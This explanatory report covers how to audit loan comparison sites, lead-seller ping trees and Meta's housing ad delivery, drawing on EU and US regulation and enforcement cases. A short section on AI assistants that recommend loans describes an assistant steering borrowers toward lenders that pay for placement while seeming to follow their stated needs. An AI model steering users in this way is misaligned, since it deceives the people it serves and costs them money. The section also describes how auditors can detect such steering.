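Article 22 still has the wording that the CJEU interpreted. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several of the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early 2026 compromise text from the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

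The Council of the EU's later draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions, as the present law does, but loosens the exception for contracts. It would let a company automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a human could also make it. If several automated methods work equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive.

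EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that talks between the institutions can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November, according to Turki.

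If the change to the contract exception became law, companies would find automated decisions easier to defend. At present, an equally effective human alternative can count against a claim that automation was necessary. According to a study for the European Trade Union Institute, reported by Turki, Uber would have been in a stronger position under the new rule. A loan site might similarly argue that automatic ranking is necessary for the service its visitors request. But the May draft's explanation of Article 22 covers when automated decisions are allowed, not what counts as a decision, so the SCHUFA ruling on that question would probably stand.

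### Four hard cases

Suppose a site places a loan offer on page three of its results, where anyone can click through to it. One visitor in ten gets that far, and of those, the usual 20 percent obtain the loan. The visitors who don't reach page three look elsewhere as often as people who never had the chance to see the offer.

| Where the offer appears | Obtain a loan if 30% look elsewhere | Obtain a loan if 90% look elsewhere |
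|---|---|---|
| Page one | 20% | 20% |
| Page three | 7.4% | 18.2% |
| Nowhere on the site | 6% | 18% |

In either market, putting an offer on page three is barely better than leaving it out. The contents of page one matter more. A borrower loses little from that placement if page one lists several lenders who would accept her on similar terms, but if every lender there would reject her, the offer on page three was her only real one.

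**An offer the site never shows** is the simplest case to assess, because the visitor cannot find it by scrolling. The assessment depends entirely on the first question, as it did for borrower Y, who could reach the credit union only while it kept its branches.

A borrower who sees only expensive loans can still borrow, so the access effect is zero if the product is defined as any loan at all. If it is defined as a loan at the lower rate she qualifies for, the effect may be very large. Over three years, a $10,000 loan costs about $1,600 in interest at 10 percent a year and about $5,300 at 30 percent. The assessor should calculate the access effect under both definitions, since a company will prefer the first. Allen & Overy's *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR* records that the authorities counted differential pricing as potentially significant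 where it may exclude a person from goods or services. If the borrower cannot afford the expensive loan and never learns of the cheaper one, the pricing excludes her. If she takes the expensive loan, the ranking has steered her to it, which may cost her thousands of dollars without being an eligibility decision.

Some sites list every loan but use an "approval odds" badge to mark some as having poor odds. Visitors can ignore the badge and apply, which counts against calling it a decision. But if hardly anyone applies for loans with a poor badge, the badge has much the same effect as hiding them. The site can measure this effect by showing the same loan without the badge to some visitors. SCHUFA is an imperfect precedent, because there a bank drew strongly on the score and rejected the applicant, whereas here the applicant relies on the score and decides not to apply. The badge's accuracy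 is crucial, because a borrower with a 20 percent chance who is wrongly shown "poor" and doesn't apply loses that chance, and nobody will find out.

### Objections to the test

Someone can decide to deny a person something she was not entitled to. Nobody is entitled to a loan from a particular bank, but the GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision. The objection that nobody is entitled to see an advertisement answers many complaints about unseen ads, but it doesn't settle whether withholding one was a decision. The objection is strongest where the advertisement was one of many routes to the product, which the first question of the test already takes into account.

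Although all marketing selects its audience, the test would not turn every leaflet into a decision. A credit union that posts leaflets in one district leaves out the next, but it has not evaluated anyone personally, and people in the next district can still walk in. The difference is one of degree, though, and some advertising would meet the test. If a landlord offered a flat only through social media ads, and the platform delivered them to some groups much more than others, people in the groups that rarely saw the ads would have no practical way to rent it. The campaign would then have determined who could live there, even if it looked like ordinary marketing.

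The best objection is that it helps people to match them with lenders likely to approve them. A site that showed every borrower every lender would lead many people to make applications that were bound to fail. Those applications waste the borrower's time, can leave marks on her credit file and cost the lender money to process.

Whether hiding a loan from unlikely applicants helps them depends on their chance of approval and on how much the loan is worth to them compared with the burden of a failed application. If 1,000 people each have a 5 percent chance of approval and all of them see the loan and apply, about 50 get it and 950 are rejected. Showing the loan does more good than harm if it is worth more than 19 times the burden of a failed application (950 ÷ 50). For a chance of approval p, the break-even ratio is (1 − p) ÷ p. If a failed application takes the equivalent of $30 in time and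 trouble, the loan has to be worth $570 to the applicant at a 5 percent chance, $120 at 20 percent and nearly $3,000 at 1 percent. Hiding the loan may well help people with a 1 percent chance, but it rarely helps people with a 20 percent chance.

A failed application also does less harm when a lender can check eligibility without affecting the credit score, so there is less reason to hide loans. A site that can forecast approval could show the loan with the forecast beside it. The borrower knows better than the site whether she needs $10,000 for a holiday or to keep her house.

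An assessor can also check whether a site really hides loans to spare people useless applications. A site with that aim would set the same minimum chance of approval for every lender. Under commission ranking, the minimum varies with the fee, as it did for lenders A and B, even though a useless application wastes just as much of the borrower's time when the lender pays the site more.

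## Auditing a loan comparison site or lead seller

To check whether a site ranks loans by commission, an outsider can have similar borrowers request the same loan there, then compare the offers they see with what lenders would have given them directly. This shows how much the ranking costs borrowers and which lenders it leaves out. The payments behind the ranking appear only in the company's records, which regulators can demand but outsiders usually can't.

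### Choosing the borrowers

An auditor needs volunteers who fill in the form truthfully, because inventing borrowers rarely works. A site like LendingTree checks the credit profile of whoever fills in the form, and an invented person has none. Knowingly making a false statement to a bank to get a loan is also a federal crime in the United States.

The auditor pairs volunteers who live in the same state and have similar credit scores, incomes and debts, but differ in the characteristic being tested, such as age or length of credit history. Both request the same loan within the same hour. Features that a borrower can choose, such as the repayment period, are easier to test because one volunteer can submit both versions. A second request may do worse because it comes second, as Günsberg and Kuhnen found on Sortter, so half the volunteers should submit the versions in reverse order.

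Some pairs should consist of identical borrowers. Sites try out new designs and lenders use up their budgets during the day, so even nearly identical borrowers can see different lists. Suppose the top lender differs in 12 of 100 identical pairs and in 47 of 100 pairs that differ only in credit history. Credit history then accounts for the 35-point difference between those rates, with a margin of error of about 12 points at this sample size.

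### Comparing the list with lenders' own terms

Each volunteer saves the whole page and notes the time, the order of the offers, each lender's rate and fees, and any label such as "best match" or "sponsored". On the same day, the volunteer asks for quotes directly from the listed lenders and from some lenders that the site leaves out. Many lenders will quote after a soft inquiry.

For a volunteer who wants $10,000 over three years, the results might look like this:

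| Loan | Annual rate | Total interest |
|---|---|---|
| First on the site's list | 14% | $2,304 |
| Cheapest on the site's list | 11% | $1,786 |
| Cheapest from any willing lender | 9% | $1,448 |

The order of the list costs this borrower $518 if she takes the first offer. The missing lender costs her another $338 even if she compares every offer on the page. The auditor should report the two figures separately, because a "sort by rate" button could save her the first amount but not the second. The calculation should include only lenders that gave the volunteer a quote, since she loses nothing by not seeing a loan she could not get.

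The auditor then compares the order of the offers with what lenders pay the site, if any lender is willing to disclose its payments. Suppose 80 lists put a more expensive offer directly above a cheaper one. If payment had no influence, the lender that pays the site more would be on top in about 40 of them. It would almost never be on top in 68 by chance. A lender that pays more might also be more likely to approve the borrower, so the auditor should count only cases in which both lenders had already made the volunteer an offer.

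An auditor without payment data can repeat the same searches for several weeks and look for lenders that move up or down although their terms have not changed. This cannot prove that payments caused the moves, but it helps the auditor choose which lenders to ask about payments.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-01* (2024), the withdrawn circular on steering, lists practices that an auditor can still use as a checklist. Each needs a different test:

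| Practice | Test from outside | Record that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The site favours lenders that pay more | Look for expensive offers above cheaper ones | Fee schedule for each lender |
| A lender pays only if the site delivers, say, 1,000 applications in 14 days | Repeat the search daily and look for a jump near the deadline | Contract and dated ranking logs |
| Lenders bid for people with certain characteristics | Change one characteristic at a time | Bid settings |
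| The site calls an offer a "match" but ignores the borrower's stated preferences | State a clear preference, such as the lowest rate | The inputs and weights in the formula |
| The site presents a narrow list as the whole market | Ask missing lenders for quotes | Reasons for leaving lenders out |
| A lead seller splits similar people among lenders to meet quotas | Send several similar people at once | Allocation rules |

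The volume target is the easiest of these to overlook, because an audit done in a single afternoon could fall on day three, when the site ranks normally.

### Testing a lead seller

Someone who visits a lead seller's site may see only one lender, or none, so the auditor has no list to save. Instead, the auditor can give each volunteer a new phone number and email address for each form. Any company that calls the number must have got it from that form, directly or through a reseller. The volunteer records who calls, what they sell and on what terms.

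This test has a serious risk because some loan forms ask for a Social Security number and bank details, which a volunteer cannot take back. In a suit against a data broker, reported by Courthouse News, the FTC alleged that buyers of loan applications included phony internet merchants. One of them, Ideal Financial, allegedly debited people's accounts for financial products they had never bought. Outside auditors should stop at the page that asks for this information. They need the company's cooperation or a regulator's powers to see what happens afterwards.

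### How a ping tree sells a lead

Many lead sellers use a ping tree, a list of buyers ranked from the highest price they will pay to the lowest. When a borrower submits a form, the software sends some of her details to the buyer at the top, which has a few seconds to accept or decline. If that buyer declines, the software tries the next one at a lower price, and so on until one accepts. The borrower usually sees only a message that the site is searching for a lender.

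Suppose a borrower needs $500 for a month. Lender P charges a $150 fee and lender Q charges $50. Each would lend to 40 of every 100 people whose leads it buys, and would lose $30 per loan to running costs and defaults.

- Lender P earns $120 per loan, so a lead is worth up to $48 to it (0.40 × $120).
- Lender Q earns $20 per loan, so a lead is worth up to $8 to it (0.40 × $20).

Lender P can outbid Q because it charges the borrower more, so P goes to the top of the tree and Q never sees the borrowers that P accepts. Each of those borrowers pays $100 more for the same loan, while the seller gets up to $40 more per lead. A lender that ignores a state's limit on interest rates has the same advantage over one that obeys it.

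An auditor cannot infer bad terms from a high bid, because the highest bidder is not always the worst lender. If Q approved 90 percent of its leads and lost only $5 per loan, a lead would be worth $40.50 to it, almost as much as to P. But lenders in a ping tree compete on what they pay the seller, and the borrower has no second offer to compare with the first, so lenders face little pressure to lower their charges.

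A ping tree can also improve a borrower's access to credit, because the software keeps trying buyers after the first one declines. The effect depends on who the last buyers are. If they are lenders, a borrower with poor credit may get an expensive loan. If they are debt-relief firms or marketers, the seller has sold the lead, but the borrower has no loan and no refusal letter.

The seller's logs record which buyers received each lead, in what order, how each responded and what the winner paid. An auditor with access to them can look at the leads that several lenders would have accepted. The seller could also run an experiment, sending one lead in every hundred through the tree in order of cost to the borrower, lowest first. A seller with 10,000 leads a month would send 100 this way and lose at most $4,000 a month, even if all of them went to Q instead of P. The auditor would learn how much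 the usual order costs borrowers.

### What regulators have alleged about lead sellers

Sales records have been the most revealing evidence in these cases. The FTC's *ITMedia Complaint*, filed in California in January 2022, concerned a group of companies that advertised loan-finding services to consumers and sold lead generation to businesses. The FTC alleged that ITMedia Solutions and its affiliates had run hundreds of websites since at least 2012. Some had names such as badcreditloans.com, and according to the National Law Review, the sites promised to share people's details with a "network of trusted lenders".

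The FTC alleged that ITMedia had sold 84 percent of the applications it received since 2016 to companies other than lenders, including marketers and sellers of debt relief and credit repair. A volunteer who got a call from a debt-relief firm would not have known that most applications went to companies that weren't lenders. ITMedia agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty. The State AG Report notes that the order also bars it from selling personal information except in limited circumstances and requires it to screen the companies it sells to. ITMedia's clients included the payday lender Lead Express, which had agreed to a $114.3 million FTC settlement in 2021, so even applicants who reached a real lender through the site were not assured of a good loan.

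The FTC's figures for the data broker were more extreme. The broker allegedly sold about 5 percent of loan applications to online lenders and the other 95 percent to non-lenders for 50 cents each. For every 100 applications, the sales to non-lenders brought in $47.50, about what one lead is worth to lender P in the example above. Buyers paying so little don't need to offer anyone a loan. The FTC made a similar allegation against Blue Global Media, which collected loan applications through dozens of websites and later settled. According to *Lead Generation Firm Blue Global Media Sold Personal Consumer Data*, the company sold the applications to virtually anyone willing to pay.

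The CFPB's case against D & D Marketing, known as T3Leads, comes closest to a complaint about a ping tree. In an amended complaint of June 2016, the bureau alleged unfair and abusive practices by a lead aggregator, a company that collects leads from many websites and resells them. According to the CFPB's later summary of its allegation, T3Leads ordered its sales mainly by the price buyers would pay. The ITMedia case was about misleading people over where their data would go, but in the T3Leads case the CFPB went further and treated the order of sale as part of the wrong.

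### What regulators have alleged about rankings and referrals

LendEDU, an American site that compares student loans and other financial products, told visitors that payments did not affect its information. The FTC alleged that it offered higher rankings and ratings to companies that paid. According to MediaPost's *LendEDU Duped Consumers With Fake Reviews, Paid Ratings*, the complaint described a refinancing company that had dropped from first place to third. A LendEDU executive allegedly asked the company for $9.50 per click to regain first place, and LendEDU officials allegedly later asked for $16 per click to keep it there. An outside auditor would have seen the lender's rank change but not the requests for payment.

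Visitors could not easily check LendEDU's reputation either. The FTC alleged that its employees, their families, friends and associates had written or made up 90 percent of its 126 reviews on Trustpilot, all with five stars. LendEDU paid $350,000 in the 2020 settlement. The order forbids the company from misrepresenting how payments affect its rankings, so a site that openly ranked by payment could comply with the same terms.

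Credit Karma agreed in 2022 to pay $3 million to settle the FTC's case over offers it labeled "pre-approved". The FTC alleged that lenders turned down almost a third of the people who applied for them. An auditor can check such a label by having volunteers apply and recording the lenders' decisions. The sample should be small because a full application usually puts a hard inquiry on the volunteer's credit file.

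Rocket Homes, a company that refers home buyers to estate agents, is an affiliate of Rocket Mortgage, one of the largest US mortgage lenders. The CFPB sued it on December 23, 2024, together with the Jason Mitchell Group, a network of estate agencies. The CFPB alleged that Rocket Homes gave agents referrals, and priority for future ones, in return for sending buyers to Rocket Mortgage. The agency also alleged that Rocket Homes pressed agents not to tell clients about products that Rocket did not offer, including programs that help with a down payment. The Mitchell Group allegedly sent Rocket thousands of clients and gave $250 gift cards to the agents who made the most referrals to favoured partners.

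Rocket called the allegations "false and a distortion of reality", according to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Sues Rocket Homes, Real Estate Brokerage Over Kickback Scheme* (2024). No court ruled on the allegations. According to the CFPB's *Rocket Homes Real Estate LLC, dba Rocket Homes*, the bureau dropped the case on February 27, 2025, and the court dismissed it the next day "with prejudice", which prevents the bureau from bringing the same claims again.

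The alleged scheme would have been hard for an outside audit to detect because the steering allegedly took place in conversations between agents and buyers, leaving no list of lenders to compare. Two matched volunteers could have posed as buyers and compared the advice they got, but only the referral agreements could have shown what Rocket offered the agents for that advice.

Regulators' records help outsiders only if regulators keep investigating and release what they find. The CFPB has done less of both. *Regulatory Rollback And Lingering Limbo* (Bieker, Kim and Groh, 2025) describes a year in which the bureau dismissed cases, withdrew guidance and ended companies' continuing duties under past settlements. *FOIA suits seek CFPB's records on Rocket, Veterans United* (Martinez, June 2026) reports lawsuits to obtain the bureau's files under the Freedom of Information Act. The bureau had allegedly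 refused to confirm or deny that it had looked into Veterans United. In September 2026, a federal judge ruled that the administration's attempt to halt the bureau's funding was unlawful and unconstitutional, and two other judges have made similar decisions (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*).

### The law on steering in mortgages and other loans

American law on steering depends on the kind of loan. The mortgage rules are still in place, but the CFPB has withdrawn or rewritten much of the rest.

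| Rule | Loans it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CFPB opinion on mortgage comparison sites (2023) | Home loans and related services | Still in effect |
| Circular 2024-01 on steering | All consumer financial products | Withdrawn May 12, 2025 |
| Regulation B: discouraging applicants | All credit | Narrower wording since July 21, 2026 |
| Regulation B: "effects test" for discrimination | All credit | Removed July 21, 2026 |

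The Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act (RESPA) bans kickbacks and referral fees in home lending. Under the CFPB's 2023 opinion, *Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act (Regulation X); Digital Mortgage Comparison-Shopping Platforms*, a comparison site receives an illegal referral fee if it presents or uses information about lenders in a way that isn't neutral, this steers the borrower towards certain lenders, and the site is paid at least partly for doing so. If one lender pays a higher fee than the others on the same site, that can itself be evidence of an illegal referral fee, unless other facts show that the extra money is not for better placement.

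In its announcement of the opinion, the CFPB gave two examples of steering, which were showing the highest payer as the best option and biasing the formula so that the comparison favours certain lenders. Some sites take payments from several lenders and rotate them through the top position. This would mislead an auditor who searched only once, because the same borrower would see a different "best" lender each time.

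The bureau did not include this opinion in its May 2025 withdrawal list. *CFPB's 2023 RESPA Guidance Remains in Effect* (Clark, 2025) reported in September 2025 that the opinion still applied, and in July 2026 the bureau's website still showed it without a withdrawal notice. A specific rule on pay-for-placement therefore covers the homeowner who wants to borrow against her house to replace the roof. RESPA would not apply if she took out an unsecured personal loan for the same roof through the same site.

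For that second loan, Circular 2024-01 used to fill the gap. It applied the Consumer Financial Protection Act's ban on "abusive" practices, which include taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer who reasonably relies on a company to act in her interests. The CFPB said a site could invite such reliance by offering to match people with the "best" or "right" loan, even if it never claimed to be objective. If the site then ranked lenders by what they paid, it could be taking unreasonable advantage. The CFPB was less concerned if a site took payments but ignored them when it ordered the list.

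The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gave three reasons for withdrawing the circular along with dozens of other documents. The bureau wanted to issue guidance only if it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It was cutting back enforcement, so it had no pressing need for guidance. And it thought nobody had relied on the documents enough to justify keeping them. None of these reasons was about whether steering is abusive.

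The notice left the statute in force and acknowledged that state attorneys general can sue under it. A state investigating a loan site could still make the circular's argument in court, but it could no longer cite the circular as the bureau's current view.

### Regulation B after the 2026 rewrite

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Its rule against discouraging applicants covers conduct before anyone applies. For this rule, "creditor" includes a business that regularly refers people to lenders or selects lenders for them, so the rule can cover loan comparison sites and lead sellers.

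The old rule banned any statement that would discourage, on a prohibited basis, a reasonable person from applying. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) narrowed the ban to statements that the creditor knows, or should know, would make a reasonable person believe the creditor would reject her or offer her worse terms because of a protected characteristic. "Statement" now means words or images. Under the new commentary, encouraging one group to apply does not count as discouraging people outside that group.

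A ranking can hide an offer from someone without using any words or images about them. If a site showed cheap loans mostly to visitors in white neighbourhoods, visitors elsewhere would see nothing they could complain about under the new rule. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the earlier protections barred lenders from choosing not to market to Black communities. The National Consumer Law Center says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the new rule substantially weakens those protections.

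Removing the effects test makes a bigger difference to an audit. The test let people challenge a neutral practice that harmed a protected group, even unintentionally, unless the company had a legitimate business reason for it. Suppose a site's minimum payment hides all cheap loans from 30 percent of Black visitors and 10 percent of white visitors. That gap could start a case under the old rule, but now someone also has to show that the site designed or applied the minimum in order to disadvantage Black borrowers. Internal emails and design documents therefore matter more than before, while outside tests matter less because they measure effects rather than intent.

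Two limits on the rewrite help the auditor. First, the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows claims based on effects alone, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it remains unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. Second, the Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, allows such claims, so the homeowner's mortgage site again faces stricter rules than a personal-loan site.

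On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups sued to overturn the rewrite. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls this the second such case. The bureau wrote the rule so that each part can survive without the others. A court could therefore restore the old wording on discouragement but not the effects test, or the reverse.

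### AI assistants that recommend loans

An AI assistant that recommends loans can steer people just as a comparison site can, and the CFPB counted chatbots among comparison tools in its 2024 circular. The CFPB pointed out that asking a person about her preferences gives the impression that the recommendation will reflect those preferences. An assistant can give that impression more strongly than a form, because it can ask why she needs the money and phrase its recommendation in terms of her answer.

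An assistant that names one or two lenders leaves out the rest. If a payment moves a lender from third choice to first, a borrower on a comparison site can still see the other lenders, but a borrower using an assistant that names only its first choice cannot.

The matched-borrower test needs changes for assistants. Their answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the auditor has to ask each question many times, always from an account with no stored history. The auditor should also vary the wording, because "cheapest loan" and "best loan for me" may produce different lenders. Suppose the assistant names lender A in 62 of 100 answers to one borrower and in 60 of 100 to another, although A is the cheapest lender for the first borrower and the most expensive for the second. The recommendation then has little to do with cost. One possible explanation is that A paid for placement, and another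 is that the model was trained on more text about A.

The company that runs the assistant can separate these explanations by switching off the paid results and asking the same questions again. If lender A's share drops from 62% to 25%, the payments account for 37 percentage points. A company that cannot run the assistant without paid results cannot show that they have no influence.

Regulation B's new wording may apply more readily to an assistant than to a list of offers, because an assistant answers in words. The commentary's example of a prohibited statement is telling an applicant not to bother applying after he says he is retired. A comparison site that drops a retired visitor's offers makes no such statement, but an assistant that advises him not to apply because he is retired does, and the transcript records it.

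## Auditing the delivery of housing ads

Matched volunteers can audit a loan site by saving the offers they receive. Renters can't save ads they never see, so an auditor of housing ads has to buy ads, vary only their content, and read the platform's own report of who saw each one. Researchers have audited Facebook this way since 2019, and their findings helped bring about a federal settlement that changed how Meta delivers housing ads in the United States.

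### How the auction chooses an audience

Whenever a space for an ad comes up in someone's feed, Meta's software runs an auction among the ads whose target audience includes that person. Meta (2023) names three components of an ad's "total value". The ad with the highest total wins the space:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the result it wants, such as a click. Meta's software usually sets it, within a budget the advertiser chooses. The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely a particular person is to click. The quality score is Meta's estimate of how good the ad is, based on features such as its image and text.

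Suppose a landlord bids $2 per click, the quality score adds half a cent, and the best rival ad is worth 3 cents for every user. For a user with a predicted click rate of 1.3 percent, the landlord's ad is worth 3.1 cents and wins. For a user with a predicted rate of 1.2 percent, it is worth 2.9 cents and loses. If the model predicts slightly lower click rates for one group on average, the ad's value falls just below 3 cents for many of its members. The ad then goes mainly to the other group, even though the landlord targeted both equally.

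An ad's audience can also be skewed when the predictions are the same for everyone. Advertisers pay more to reach some people than others, so a landlord with a small budget loses the auctions for people who cost more to reach. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) ran identical ads targeted at the same audience on budgets from $1 to $50 a day. Men made up more than 55 percent of the people who saw the ad at the lowest budgets and less than 45 percent at the highest. A small landlord and a large developer could therefore reach different people with the same ad.

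### Running a pair of ads

An auditor who runs one ad and finds that 60 percent of its viewers were white has learned little. White users may spend more time on the platform, or cost less to reach that day. A second ad solves this problem, because the same conditions affect both. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write two housing ads that differ only in content, meaning the text, the image and the page they link to.
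2. Build one target audience with equal numbers of people from each group, and use it for both ads.
3. Start the ads at the same moment, with the same budget, objective and bidding settings.
4. Record how many different people in each group saw each ad.
5. Repeat with new audiences, to check that the result was not a fluke.

Suppose each ad reaches 1,000 people, and 45 percent of the first ad's viewers are Black compared with 55 percent of the second's. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so the 10-point difference is 4.5 standard errors, well above the threshold of about 2.6 that Ali and colleagues used for significance. Both ads competed against the same rivals for the same people, so the difference must come from how the platform handled their content.

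The choice of ads determines what the audit can prove. If one ad is for a cheap flat and the other for an expensive one, Meta can answer that its model correctly predicted who could afford each. A later audit of job ads tested the equivalent objection and found that differences in qualifications did not explain the skew. For housing, an auditor could advertise two flats with the same rent in the same neighbourhood, from landlords whose existing tenants differ, so that affordability could not explain a difference in delivery.

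### Working out the race of the people who saw an ad

Meta tells advertisers the age, gender and location of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. Ali and colleagues used location to infer it. North Carolina's public voter records include each voter's race, so they uploaded lists of white voters from Raleigh–Durham and Wilmington and Black voters from Charlotte, Greensboro and other areas. A viewer in Raleigh was therefore almost certainly from the white list, and a viewer in Charlotte from the Black list. They also built a second audience with the areas reversed, in case people in different areas preferred different homes. About 10 percent of the ads went to people outside the chosen areas, whose race remained unknown.

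Only a few states publish voters' race. Elsewhere, auditors can estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and neighbourhood with census figures to give a probability for each race. The method misclassifies many people, and these errors make discrimination harder to detect.

Suppose an ad reaches 40 of every 100 white people in the audience and 30 of every 100 Black people, a true gap of 10 points. The auditor's estimate of race is right 80 percent of the time for both groups, so one in five people on each list belongs on the other.

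- In the list labelled white, the ad reaches 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 30 = 38 percent.
- In the list labelled Black, it reaches 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 40 = 32 percent.

The auditor measures a gap of 6 points. With two groups, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by a factor equal to the sum of the two accuracy rates minus one, here 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. An auditor who knows the accuracy rates can divide 6 by 0.6 to recover the true gap of 10 points.

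Real error rates can be much higher. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, applied BISG to a sample of 100,000 North Carolina voters. About 47 percent of the people it labelled Black were white, and about 14 percent of those it labelled white were Black. At those rates, an auditor would measure a true gap of 10 points as about 3.5, and would need about eight times as many viewers to detect it with the same confidence.

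Imana, Korolova and Heidemann also proved that wrong race labels shrink any gap in delivery between the two ads but do not create one. Meta therefore cannot dismiss a significant skew on the grounds that the auditor guessed people's race, but an audit that finds no skew may simply have had poor labels. The proof assumes that delivery depends on a person's true race, or on behaviour closely tied to it. The researchers tested their correction method, which adjusts the viewer counts for the expected labelling error, in simulations rather than on live ads.

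### What the first audit found

In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) accused Facebook of enabling housing discrimination. Facebook replied that HUD had no evidence that Facebook's ad delivery system played a role. Ali and colleagues tested whether it did, spending more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads.

The housing ads varied between renting and buying and between cheap and luxurious. Each linked to real listings in North Carolina, and all of them ran for 12 hours with the same target audiences and budget. Another ad, with no housing content, served as a baseline. White people made up an estimated 27 percent of the people shown ads for luxury rentals and 49 percent of those shown ads for cheap houses to buy, although the advertiser's choices were the same. Delivery differed little by gender.

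Surprisingly, the luxury rentals went to the most heavily Black audience. The baseline ad had a similar audience, which suggests that the cheap houses for sale were the unusual case. An auditor should not assume which group an ad will miss. Ali and colleagues could not determine which feature of the ads caused the difference, or whether their results apply to housing ads in general.

Another of their experiments showed that the skew begins before users react to an ad. They took pictures that would stereotypically appeal to men or to women and made them 98 percent transparent, so that users saw a blank white square. When they targeted all American adults, the audience was about 58 percent men for ads with the invisible "male" pictures and 44 percent for the invisible "female" ones. Since users could not see the pictures, Facebook's software had evidently classified them and used the result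 to choose viewers. A landlord's choice of photograph can therefore affect who is shown an ad for a flat.

Later audits found skewed delivery in education ads. Another audit showed that Facebook's tool for finding audiences similar to an advertiser's existing customers was still biased after the company modified it under a 2019 settlement. Since the system for housing ads changed in 2023, the main question for auditors has been how well the change works.

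### The 2022 settlement and the Variance Reduction System

HUD's investigation led the US Justice Department to sue Meta. The department alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms relied partly on characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects, such as race and sex. The court approved a settlement on June 27, 2022, six days after the department sued, so no judge ruled on the allegations. According to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Meta paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Act. It also stopped using its similar-audience tool for housing ads and agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

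VRS compares two groups. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has recently seen any ad on Meta's platforms. The actual audience is the people who saw this ad. The "variance" between them is half the sum of the differences in each group's share. In this example the ad has gone to too many white users:

| | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
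| Eligible audience | 20% | 15% | 55% | 10% |
| Actual audience | 12% | 13% | 66% | 9% |
| Difference | 8 | 2 | 11 | 1 |

The differences add up to 22, and the variance is half of that, 11 percent. Meta would have to give 11 of every 100 showings to different groups to match the eligible audience.

The shares are based on impressions (showings of an ad) rather than people. Someone who saw 300 ads in the past month counts three times as much towards the eligible audience as someone who saw 100. If women make up half of the people a landlord targets but see 60 percent of the ads shown to that group, VRS aims to give women 60 percent of the landlord's impressions.

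Once an ad has been shown enough times, the software measures its variance and starts to change the landlord's bids. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Mashayekhi and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta built this system. For each user, a model trained by trial and error determines whether to raise or lower the bid, and the software multiplies the bid by a fixed amount. For past housing ads, the increase would have put the ad at the top of the auction about 40 percent of the time, and the decrease would have put it at the bottom about 85 percent of the time. The model receives a summary of the person's past behaviour and the direction in which the ad's audience is off balance, but not any individual's race or gender. This can work only because behaviour on the platform correlates with race and gender.

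In a two-week test on live ads, this version cut the share of housing ads with a variance above 10 percent by 76 percent for gender and 54 percent for race. The settlement then set targets that rose in three stages during 2023. The table covers ads with more than 1,000 showings, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the court made up the vast majority of housing ads. The results come from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that acted as outside reviewer.

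| Housing ads that must meet the limit | Final target | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by estimated race of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by estimated race of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target, though about one ad in seven still had a variance by race above 10 percent. Guidehouse recalculated the figures and matched Meta's results to the decimal. This is limited confirmation, because Guidehouse used totals that Meta supplied and ran no ads of its own. It also tested Meta's method on artificial data and found that the results were sensitive to the cut-off Meta uses when it estimates race, but considered the cut-off reasonable. Meta estimates race with BISG, so the errors that make gaps look smaller in outside audits may also make Meta's variance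 look smaller than it is.

### An outside test of the system

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested VRS without Meta's help. Meta applies VRS to any ad that the advertiser declares to be about housing. Running a real housing ad undeclared would have broken Meta's rules, so the researchers took ads for other things, such as golf and a hair product, and declared one of two copies of each as housing. The two copies had the same content, budget and audience mix, but only the declared one went through VRS.

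They ran 36 pairs, half to measure race and half to measure gender. In all 18 race pairs, the variance was above 10 percent without VRS and below 10 percent with it, and in 15 it fell below 5 percent. Gender was mostly well balanced even without VRS. Outsiders do not know Meta's exact target for each ad, so Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads that had gone through VRS. This may make VRS look somewhat more accurate than it is, since they judged it against its own average. But VRS clearly moved very different ads towards a similar mix of viewers.

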